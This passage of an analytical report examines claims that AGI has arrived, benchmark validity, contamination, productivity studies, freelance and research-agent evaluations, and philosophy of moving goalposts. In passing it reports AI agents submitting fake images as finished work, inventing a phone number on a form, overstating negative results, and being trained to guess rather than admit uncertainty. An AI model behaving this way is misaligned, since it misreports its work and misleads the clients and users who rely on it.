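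The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal, examined both men's statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and found that neither gave "a particular definition, test, or evidentiary threshold". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) said Brockman was using the charter's definition, but it quoted the "generally smarter than humans" wording from 2023, which isn't in the charter. The AGI Society also warned against crediting Astra with what other systems had done. A more capable internal model produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

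Both companies had financial reasons to welcome the news. The Next Web reported that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and Huang wrote in his post that 400,000 more Nvidia chips would soon be running. OpenAI no longer had a contractual reason to declare AGI, but it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to go on raising money. These motives are a reason to ask for better evidence, though they don't make the claims false. But OpenAI's official account never used the term "AGI" at the launch, and on the day of Huang's post the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay urging extreme caution.

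The charge of lowering the bar best fits Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In early 2023 OpenAI said AGI could "elevate humanity". *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* (Heath) quotes his later guess that it would arrive sooner than most people think and "matter much less". At about the same time, he said it might arrive in 2025 (Fortune, 2025). By September 2026 he was calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while suggesting that it was "sort of" here. Since he gave no definition on either occasion, nobody can tell whether he kept the same idea of AGI and came to expect less from it, or began using the word for something weaker. Microsoft's rights still depended on the word when he made the "matter much less" remark.

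Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* responded that Marcus had helped write a 2025 definition that compares AI with a well-educated adult, but now cited ten tasks from a bet. Some of those tasks, it argued, looked more like tests of superintelligence. Marcus did not invent them in response to Astra, since he had agreed on them with the policy researcher Miles Brundage in late 2024, but he did use the harder of two standards he had endorsed.

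### The argument that AGI already exists

Four academics in philosophy, computer science and linguistics had made a more careful case seven months earlier. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in the journal Nature, argued that it does. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are generally intelligent.

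They start from the assumption that people have general intelligence, and they propose to judge machines as we judge one another, by accumulating evidence rather than setting one decisive test. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
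- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues say that the best language models have reached the first two levels. They don't require the third, because few people reach it and we don't conclude that everyone else lacks general intelligence. This is a strong reply to critics who demand that a machine match Einstein, but a weaker one to those who ask for something ordinary people do every day, such as learning a new job.

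The philosopher's blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they meant the same thing. The difference would matter to an optimist who bet in 2018 that AGI, as OpenAI's charter defines it, would exist by 2026. Even if Chen and colleagues are right about general intelligence, the optimist would not have won, because olympiad medals do not show that machines outperform people at most paid work.

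Their standard is lower than Gubrud's, which would require machines to take over most of the thinking in a factory or an army. But they have moved the goalposts only if they once accepted something like Gubrud's standard, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they did. The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had already made a similar claim in 2023. Their Noema essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, compares language models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that we now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though every later one surpassed it.

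Agüera y Arcas thinks other people have raised the bar. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that many who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence. Musser distinguishes an intelligence's breadth from its level. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Someone who cares mainly about breadth can say AGI arrived years ago, and someone who also wants human-level reliability can deny it, without either having changed their mind. Goertzel approved a definition in 2023 that required both. After using Astra, he said it worked faster than he did but lacked a creative spark.

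### An innocent explanation

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI to a region whose borders matter only when someone gets close. Somebody planning a trip from Canada to the Alps doesn't need to know exactly which foothills count. In 2018 no machine could win a mathematics olympiad medal or do most paid work better than people, so nobody had to say which of these AGI required. By February 2026 machines had won the medals but did not yet outperform people at most paid work, and people who had used the term AGI for years discovered that they had meant different things by it.

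Irving's comparison explains the dispute over the Nature comment well, as well as why Brockman's single moment never came. It doesn't fit the contract. Money depended on where AGI began, so OpenAI and Microsoft set a precise threshold in 2023, when AGI still seemed some way off. The comparison is also a poor excuse for the September declarations, because anyone who announces that AGI has arrived should be able to say what they are counting as AGI.

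### Would it help to drop AGI as a target?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, want researchers to stop aiming for AGI. They argue that people aren't general either. Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because we compare him with other humans, and a chess program can easily beat him. They also reject seven published definitions of AGI. They say that no machine with finite resources could satisfy a definition covering every possible task, and that a definition covering only human tasks or valuable ones isn't really general. They also reject the charter's definition because checking it would take an ever-growing list of tests.

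Much of this argument depends on reading "general" to mean "universal". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind raised that objection in 2025, when LeCun's side made the argument. A general hospital, for example, doesn't treat every conceivable disease. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, but few people who use the term AGI have claimed otherwise.

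Their replacement, superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), is a system that can learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks they cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. This helps because a company that reports a speed has to say what it measured, whereas Huang could declare AGI without measuring anything.

But the new target leaves the old choices open. One system might learn to prepare tax returns in an hour but never be able to learn to repair a boiler, while another could learn both but need a month for each. Goldfeder and colleagues don't say how to weigh the first system's speed against the second's range, or how fast is fast enough. In their abstract, the system must master anything "important" that people can do, but their formal definition covers any human task, which would need the same endless list of tests as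 the charter. They admit that they have not defined which tasks outside the human range are useful, and they leave that debate to others.

They also say that SAI points towards self-supervised learning and world models, internal simulations that a machine can use for planning. LeCun has promoted this approach for years, so his group has a stake in its definition too, though a scientific one. Measuring learning speed also requires first deciding whether an AI bookkeeper that saves its corrections in a file has learned anything.

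## How much real ability does a high test score show?

Four academics argued in Nature that AGI already exists, relying heavily on test results such as olympiad medals. Critics reply that a machine can do well on a test without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. People overrated computers in this way long before anyone compared AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

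Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA, expected anyone who saw its simple rules to realise that it understood nothing. But Bender recounts that his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private, and that some psychologists hoped it would bring psychotherapy to more people. The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a program with understanding because it produces fluent language. Bender thinks this happens because we read any text by working out what the writer must have meant, so we imagine a mind behind the words even when there isn't one. The sociologist Sherry Turkle also noticed that many users avoided questions that would have confused ELIZA, so they rarely saw it fail.

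Drew McDermott warned in his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* that AI researchers were fooling themselves. Naming a procedure UNDERSTAND makes it sound as if it understands, whatever it does. McDermott suggested naming it G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it had something to do with understanding. His advice also applies to benchmarks. A 90% score on a test called "Reasoning" sounds like an achievement in reasoning, but people would ask what the questions were if the test were called "Test 34".

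### Do benchmarks live up to their names?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that nobody can measure an ability such as mathematical reasoning directly. Researchers have to infer it from test scores, and they can check the inference by comparing tests. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), so if two mathematics tests rank the same ten models in opposite orders, they can't both be measuring the same thing. Tests of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity). If a mathematics test ranks the models exactly as a spelling test does, both may be measuring something else, such as how well a model follows instructions.

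Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how researchers build benchmarks for language models. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for keywords, which left 2,189. A language model narrowed these to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a set of questions about each. The table gives some of the results.

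| What a good benchmark needs | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| A clear definition of the ability | 78% gave a definition, but people dispute almost half of these definitions |
| Tasks that resemble real use | Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks |
| A fair sample of possible questions | 12% took all their questions from whatever data was easy to get |
| An estimate of how much scores vary by chance | 16% gave one or ran a statistical test |
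| Evidence that the test measures the ability | 53% offered some |

Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. The percentages are approximate because two experts reading the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also stops in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences, so it misses many of the tests people argue about now.

A badly designed test can still give useful scores, and a good test may support a modest claim but not an ambitious one. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, to be a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning. They have a similar worry about benchmarks that borrow questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Because the competition bans calculators, its questions use numbers that are easy to work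 with, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They excluded eight benchmarks with unusable or uninformative results and compared how the other 48 ranked the models. The rankings from reasoning tests matched those from knowledge tests about as closely as they matched those from other reasoning tests. So a high score on a reasoning test may be weak evidence of reasoning ability in particular.

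Optimists can read this result differently. If one broad ability drives performance on most tests, tests of reasoning and knowledge will agree even if both are well made. Desai and colleagues say their analysis doesn't separate out this general ability. We therefore can't tell from their rankings whether the benchmarks fail to distinguish between abilities or the models are good at many things at once.

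BBQ is a benchmark for social bias. A typical question describes a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't say. A biased model may pick the man, but so may an unbiased model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. Recent commercial releases often report this score as their only measure of bias.

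### Why a score can be too high

The simplest reason is contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data. Suppose a model can really solve 60% of a certain kind of problem but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions on the test. Its score will be

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68,

or 68%, and nothing in the score reveals where the extra eight points came from.

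To measure how much contamination had raised scores on GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues wrote more than a thousand new problems of the same style and difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports that the accuracy of some models fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Models that were better at reproducing the original questions tended to lose more. But the best models lost almost nothing, and every model tested could solve problems it had never seen. Contamination had raised some of the scores, but most of the ability they showed was real.

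Bean and colleagues recommend that test designers keep some questions secret and generate fresh ones. They also describe a slower problem that secrecy won't solve. When thousands of researchers work on the same benchmark, they keep the techniques that raise scores and drop the others. After a few years their methods suit that benchmark unusually well, even if no model has ever seen its questions.

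Developers can also train for a test deliberately. Much of their recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that any task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train on. Some benchmark software also serves as training software. Practising for a test isn't cheating, and someone who practises for a driving test usually learns to drive, but it becomes a problem when the resulting skill works only on the test.

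Kapoor and colleagues mention one such case in medicine. Suppose a model can correctly answer 70 out of 100 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. If it responds "I'm not sure" to the other 30, it scores 70. If it guesses on them, its expected score is 77.5. Training for the test will therefore teach it to guess, and a doctor who relies on it will get 22 or 23 wrong answers instead of "I'm not sure".

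The website LMArena ranks chatbots by showing visitors two anonymous answers and asking which is better. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation, which came second. The version Meta released to the public came 32nd when the site tested it, TechCrunch reported that month.

Benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to mark. Bean and colleagues found that 81% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, which gives credit only if the model's answer is identical to the stored one. This works for arithmetic but not for a business plan. The marking method can also affect which models look best. Desai and colleagues compared tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They found that a shared format, such as multiple choice, predicted how similarly two tests ranked the models, and did so about twice as strongly as a shared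 subject.

Automatic marking can also make scores too low. An agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision) may be able to do a job but fail because a website asks it to prove that it is human. A person could complete the check in seconds, but nobody can do this for hundreds of test runs. Kapoor and colleagues therefore think that benchmarks both overstate and understate what AI can do, and that the errors don't neatly cancel out.

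### When a machine takes a test made for people

Examiners leave many abilities out of a test because they can take them for granted in people. A law examination doesn't check whether the candidate can remember a client from one week to the next, because any person who can pass it can do that. A language model may pass the same examination and remember nothing about a client once the conversation leaves its context window.

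Language models can now score above the human average on IQ tests. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that skill at these puzzles may go together with a broader set of abilities in people, but that psychologists have at best established this link only for humans. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others, in combinations that no human shows. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and think there are too many kinds of goals and environments for any single number to sum it up.

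Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same reasoning to critics who emphasise silly mistakes. Researchers can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by altering it too slightly for people to notice. Marcus cited such failures in 2018 as evidence that deep learning is superficial. The two compare these failures to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone but which nobody takes as proof that people lack general intelligence. The comparison is a good defence against criticism of a few odd errors, but a weaker one when the failure has practical consequences. If a machine regularly loses its instructions halfway through a job, it can't do the job, whether or not we call it intelligent.

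Their warning about inferring one ability from another can be tested on machines. The results of Desai and colleagues suggest that models that score high on one capability benchmark tend to score high on others. Finding out whether high scores also go with success at work requires evidence from beyond benchmarks.

### Did higher scores make programmers more productive?

A tool that does well in tests can do much worse in practice. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a medical example in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Before chatbots arrived, American hospitals used a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases.

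Programming offers a better comparison for language models, because they have done especially well on coding benchmarks and millions of programmers use them. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. They expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed the saving had been 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, according to METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025).

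One of the models they used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could solve more than 60% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real software issues. The two results are compatible. The benchmark accepts any code that passes its automated tests, whereas a project's maintainers also care about documentation, style and whether the code will be easy to understand later. These programmers also knew their projects so well that an assistant could help them less than it would help a newcomer.

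In August 2025, METR began repeating the experiment with newer tools. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), it estimated that programmers from the first trial now finished about 18% sooner with AI and new recruits about 4% sooner. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no saving. METR thought the real saving was probably larger, but it was hard to measure because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

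Critics who still quote the 19% slowdown are therefore describing models that developers have long since replaced. The programmers' mistaken impressions are more worrying, because they had used AI for dozens of hours and still didn't notice it was slowing them down. Newer models may save time, but their users' enthusiasm isn't good evidence of how much.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied what programmers produced rather than how long they took. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Someone measuring only the amount of code would think AI had almost tripled output, but people who use software would have noticed much less change. Patel similarly contrasts impressive models with useful ones.

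The smaller number doesn't show that the AI was bad at coding. Suppose writing code takes up 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The whole job then takes

0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 ≈ 0.77

of the original time, which allows about 30% more releases. I chose 36% to fit the result, but the calculation shows how an excellent tool can have a modest effect when people still have to decide what to build and check that it works. The study is strong evidence against treating code as finished software, but weak evidence about what the models themselves cannot do.

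### What happened on paid freelance work?

Optimists can point to *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test that avoids many of these problems. It gave AI agents projects that clients had paid human freelancers to do. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), describes the design. The 240 projects came from freelancers on the website Upwork and covered 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Half had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the percentage of projects that pass.

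| Date | Best system | Projects that passed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports the latest best result, 41.3%, up from 2.5% just over a year earlier. Critics who cited the earlier figure as proof that high scores meant little for real work now have to explain the increase.

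Part of the improvement came from the harness, the software around a model that controls its inputs, memory and available actions. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the index, added a second agent to review the work as a demanding client would. This agent opened the files, compared them with the client's instructions and sent them back for changes until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, so the larger budget may explain some of its lead.

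Whether the model or the harness deserves credit for a result matters for some claims but not others. A client who receives a usable floor plan doesn't care which one produced it. But a critic who says that language models alone lack some ability could accept the result and argue that the harness supplied that ability.

The July update also showed why human judges are worth paying for. The Center tried replacing them with AI judges, which ranked the models in roughly the right order but overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, and only someone who opened the 3D model itself could discover this.

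Even with human judges, the index can't show whether an agent would get better at working for the same client over several months, because each project is a separate commission. It also doesn't show how well agents do in other workplaces. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

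### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Some critics now accept that the progress is real but think it is uneven. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones.

Reinforcement learning gives us good reason to expect a gap between test scores and real ability, because it needs a score for every attempt. A computer can check a mathematical proof or run a program's tests millions of times, but judging whether a research question was worth asking takes an expert, who may need days. Models therefore get far more practice at tasks a computer can check.

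Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan rely on an experiment that all three helped to run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two AI papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further computing power for experiments. It could search the web, but the answers weren't there because the researchers had not published the papers. The researchers then marked each agent's paper as they would a submission to a leading conference.

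The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored two and one out of six, both clear rejections. They came up with research directions similar to the human researchers' own, but tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, got negative results and presented these as important findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. They also ignored instructions about paper length.

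The agents could get criticism from AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. They had less trouble recognising a bad result than knowing what to do about it. On the Remote Labor Index, by contrast, the Center for AI Safety believed that criticism from a second agent led to better work. An agent doing freelance work can add a missing file or correct a colour, whereas a researcher with a poor experiment may have to throw away three days' work.

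Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness and saw nearly all the same failures, so a fault in the first harness is unlikely to explain them. However, both models are older than November's leading models.

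AI agents can complete some messy tasks. Kapoor and colleagues asked one to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which involved filling in forms, writing a privacy policy and getting through Apple's review. It succeeded, but a human had to intervene once, when it could not find login details it had stored. It also invented a phone number for the reviewers. The project cost about $1,000. Development accounted for $25, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied.

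These experiments support the claim that there is a gap, but they don't show that it is growing. A test of that would give successive models comparable open-ended tasks and check whether their results fall further behind those on checkable tasks. The Remote Labor Index comes closest to such a test, since only people can judge its projects reliably, and its scores have risen very fast. But its projects come with clear instructions and a professional's finished work for comparison, so they are easier to judge than original research. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with more papers and newer models, which would show whether grades for research rise as quickly.

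## When is it fair to change a test after a machine has passed it?

If future agents get good grades for original research, some critics will probably say that writing papers was never the right test. They may be avoiding a result they dislike, or they may have learned something about the test by watching a machine pass it.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, defended critics who change their tests for the second reason. He conceded that optimists are often right to accuse critics of moving the goalposts. But he said that if someone had shown him Gemini 3 (a Google model from late 2025) in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. General understanding, reasoning and few-shot learning (picking up a task from a handful of examples) had looked like the last obstacles to AGI, which he defined as the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work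 jobs completely. Models gained all three abilities but the jobs remained, so he concluded that intelligence and work involve more than he had realised.

Patel describes this as correcting his definition of AGI, but he was still waiting for machines that can do people's jobs. He had changed his mind about which abilities they would need. A garage owner who wants cars mended does something similar if she hires mechanics by written exam, finds that some who pass can't do the work, and adds a practical test.

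Patel's argument also has to rule out the explanation that companies take years to adopt any new technology. He calls this explanation "cope" and quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants join the economy immediately. Patel thinks AI workers with human-level ability would be even easier to take on, because they could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and a manager could copy one that had already proved reliable. He estimates that AI labs' revenue was about 10,000 times too small for their models to be as capable as human knowledge workers.

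The comparison with immigrants leaves out some obstacles that AI faces, since an immigrant can sign a contract, hold a professional licence and prove to a website that she is human. But slow adoption can't explain everything. Programmers who already used AI produced far more code but only 30% more finished software. A machine with all of a programmer's abilities could also have decided what to build and checked that it worked. Patel had brought his forecasts sharply forward by the time he recorded *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), but he still called it "totally wrong" to think that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

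### What is a pass worth once someone finds a shortcut?

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new system is generally intelligent. She gives it a test that a general system would pass 95% of the time and any other system 5% of the time. If it passes, her estimate rises to

0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68,

or 68%. A month later, a colleague shows that narrow systems can often pass by exploiting a habit of the people who wrote the questions. Their pass rate is really 60%, so the estimate should have been

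0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.60) ≈ 0.15,

or 15%. The system and its score are the same as before, but she is right to be much less impressed. Unlike the chess win in the earlier example, which fast search made worthless as evidence, this pass still counts for a little, because it raises her estimate from 10% to 15%.

How far she should lower her estimate depends on the strength of the evidence for the shortcut. If she only suspects a shortcut and gives it a 50% chance of existing, the pass rate for narrow systems averages 32.5% and her estimate is about 25%. A critic who says that a model has probably memorised the answers, but hasn't checked, can therefore justify only part of the reduction that a confirmed shortcut would justify.

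Failing the test is still strong evidence against general intelligence, even after the colleague's discovery. If the system had failed, her estimate would have dropped from 10% to about 1%, because a general system would hardly ever fail. She can therefore stop treating a pass as proof of general intelligence and still treat it as a requirement without contradicting herself.

Patel had noticed that something he expected to follow from general intelligence hadn't happened, not that the machine had used a shortcut. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 68% chance that the system is general after the first pass, then sees that people still do most office jobs. This would certainly be the case if the system were narrow. If companies would rush to use a general system, there might be only a 10% chance that people would still do most of those jobs, and her estimate would fall to 17%. If companies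 are slow and that chance is 70%, her estimate would fall only to 60%. Patel's defence therefore depends heavily on his view that companies would adopt a general system quickly.

### How Popper and Lakatos judged revisions

Philosophers of science have argued about the same problem for a century, because scientists also revise theories when the evidence goes against them. In 1919 astronomers photographed stars near the sun during an eclipse and found them slightly out of place, as Einstein's theory of gravity had predicted. Karl Popper, then a student, was impressed that Einstein had risked a prediction the photographs could have refuted. In the lecture *Science* (Popper, 1962), he contrasted this with a conversation he had in 1919 with the psychologist Alfred Adler. Popper described a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it with the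 theory at once, without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler could presumably now add this case to that experience.

Popper thought that people can always rescue a failed theory by adding an assumption or reinterpreting what it meant, but that doing so makes the theory less scientific. To test a theory properly, they have to agree beforehand which observations would refute it. His chapter *Falsifiability*, from *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, is more permissive. It allows a new assumption only if it makes the theory easier to refute. Scientists may also change a definition, but they must then test the theory again as if it were new, and they may not change how they use a word without saying so. Under these rules, a company can openly redefine AGI, but it can't assume that evidence gathered for the old definition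 also supports the new one.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought Popper was too quick to give up on theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* gives the example of Mercury, whose orbit didn't fit Newton's theory. Astronomers knew this for decades but kept the theory until Einstein offered a better one, and Lakatos thought they were right. Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, proposed judging a whole series of revisions. The series is progressive if each new version predicts something unexpected and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating otherwise. He also dismissed revisions that resolve a contradiction merely by changing what the words mean. In this report, an ad hoc revision is one that saves a claim from a failed prediction and predicts nothing new.

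Astronomers made a progressive revision when Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. They proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be. Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune. Lakatos's example of the opposite was Marxism. Marxists had expected the first socialist revolution in the most industrialised society, and they found an explanation only after it happened in Russia.

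*Summits and Goalposts*, an essay by the blogger gus1365199, applies Lakatos's distinction to AI. It defends the makers of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks, who released harder versions as models caught up with people on the old ones. The essay compares each release to predicting where Neptune would be, because each new version specifies in advance the abilities that models still need to show. That is far better than denying that the last result counted. But Galle might have found no planet there, whereas models' low scores are guaranteed if designers choose puzzles because current models fail them. Low scores on such puzzles therefore don't confirm any theory of intelligence.

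New predictions aren't enough to make a revision good. Smid (2022), in *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions*, imagines a theory that all bread nourishes. In August 1951 at least five people in the French village of Pont-Saint-Esprit died after eating bread. Someone could save the theory by making an exception for bread from that village in that month, but the exception, though accurate, would explain nothing. A better revision is that the bread contained ergot, which is poisonous. Smid argues that a revision is ad hoc if it lacks an explanation of why the problem arose, or support for that explanation, when we can reasonably expect both. His test rules out some revisions that meet Lakatos's first condition. "Bread baked there in August never nourishes" makes a new prediction about next August, but it doesn't explain what was wrong with the bread.

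Saying that chess doesn't count is like the exception for one village, but saying that computers can win at chess by searching very fast is like the ergot explanation, because it also helps us predict which other games computers will win the same way.

Patel's own revision does fairly well on these tests. He said openly that his old standard had been wrong, and explained that most jobs require people to keep learning skills specific to their company. He is less convincing about the future. He expects that by 2030 he will be saying "We also need X, Y, and Z" before AI can do all knowledge work. Since he doesn't know what X, Y and Z are, he could add to the list indefinitely, although the jobs themselves are a fixed target that machines could one day reach.

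### Two revisions after one bet

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that AI would be able to combine objects correctly in a picture by June 2025. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the best image generator of the time tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought that fixing this would require a real internal model of the world, and suspected that it was as hard as the whole problem of AI. Alexander would win if a model got every detail right in at least one of ten images for three of the five prompts they agreed on. He reported in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that GPT-4o had managed all five.

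Marcus agreed in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won, but denied that GPT-4o had mastered the general skill. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. He asked GPT-4o for a stage with characters including a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row.

Marcus had not moved his goalposts. He had stayed out of the bet in 2022 because he considered it stupid, and had written that month that the general pattern of failure mattered more than any particular prompt. His explanation is also testable, because a model that had only memorised the prompts should fail on similar new ones. But one of his own results counts against it. GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist held up a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it, which is very similar to the prompts in the bet.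 The prompts it failed were stranger as well as newer, so we can't tell whether it failed because they were strange or because they were new.

Marcus also made a new prediction, that clear failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limits inherent in LLMs. This is more than an ad hoc revision, since anyone who expects scaling to solve the problem should predict the opposite. But "easy" is too vague. Marcus said he had found half a dozen failures in less than an hour, and if he had made that the threshold, someone else could check the prediction.

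Alexander had long argued that pattern-matching and understanding differ only in degree, and that AI would keep improving by matching deeper patterns. After winning, he asked GPT-4o for a picture of a fox wearing lipstick and reading a newspaper, with a basketball under its arm and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. The model made mistakes. He accepted that a smart person could complete a prompt of any complexity, so he also had to explain the difference. He suggested that the model was like someone trying to remember a long description after hearing it once. He thought the problem should disappear when systems can draw part of the picture, check the prompt and then draw the rest.

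This revision explains the failure and predicts what will fix it. Alexander admitted that he couldn't prove it, and that the model, unlike a person who hears the prompt once, has it in front of it the whole time. But he gave no date for the prediction, and he allowed that developers might have to add the planning skills by hand. If they do, critics who said LLMs wouldn't manage this by scaling alone will have been partly right, and he didn't say whether he would count that against his view.

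Researchers could test both explanations in one experiment, using new prompts that separately vary the number of details and how unusual each one is. If the model is running out of something like memory, it should get a picture with ten ordinary details wrong more often than one with three, and drawing in stages should help. If it depends on having seen similar pictures, it should tend to get a five-legged dog wrong even when the dog is the only thing in the picture.

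### What does a record of failed claims show?

Alexander also drew a broader lesson from the bet, writing that whenever people had claimed that AI could never do something without real understanding, it had later done so with better pattern-matching. If that is true, we might expect the next such claim to fail too.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimates like this. If something has happened *s* times out of *n*, the probability that it will happen next time is

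(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Laplace's rule assumes we begin with no idea of the true rate, and it works as if we had already seen one success and one failure. Suppose an optimist lists five abilities that critics once said AI lacked and would not gain with current methods, and machines have since gained all five. The rule gives a 6/7 chance, or 86%, that the next such claim will also fail. Now suppose a critic adds three claims that are still unresolved and counts them as having survived. The record becomes five failed claims out of eight, and the rule gives 6/10, or 60%.

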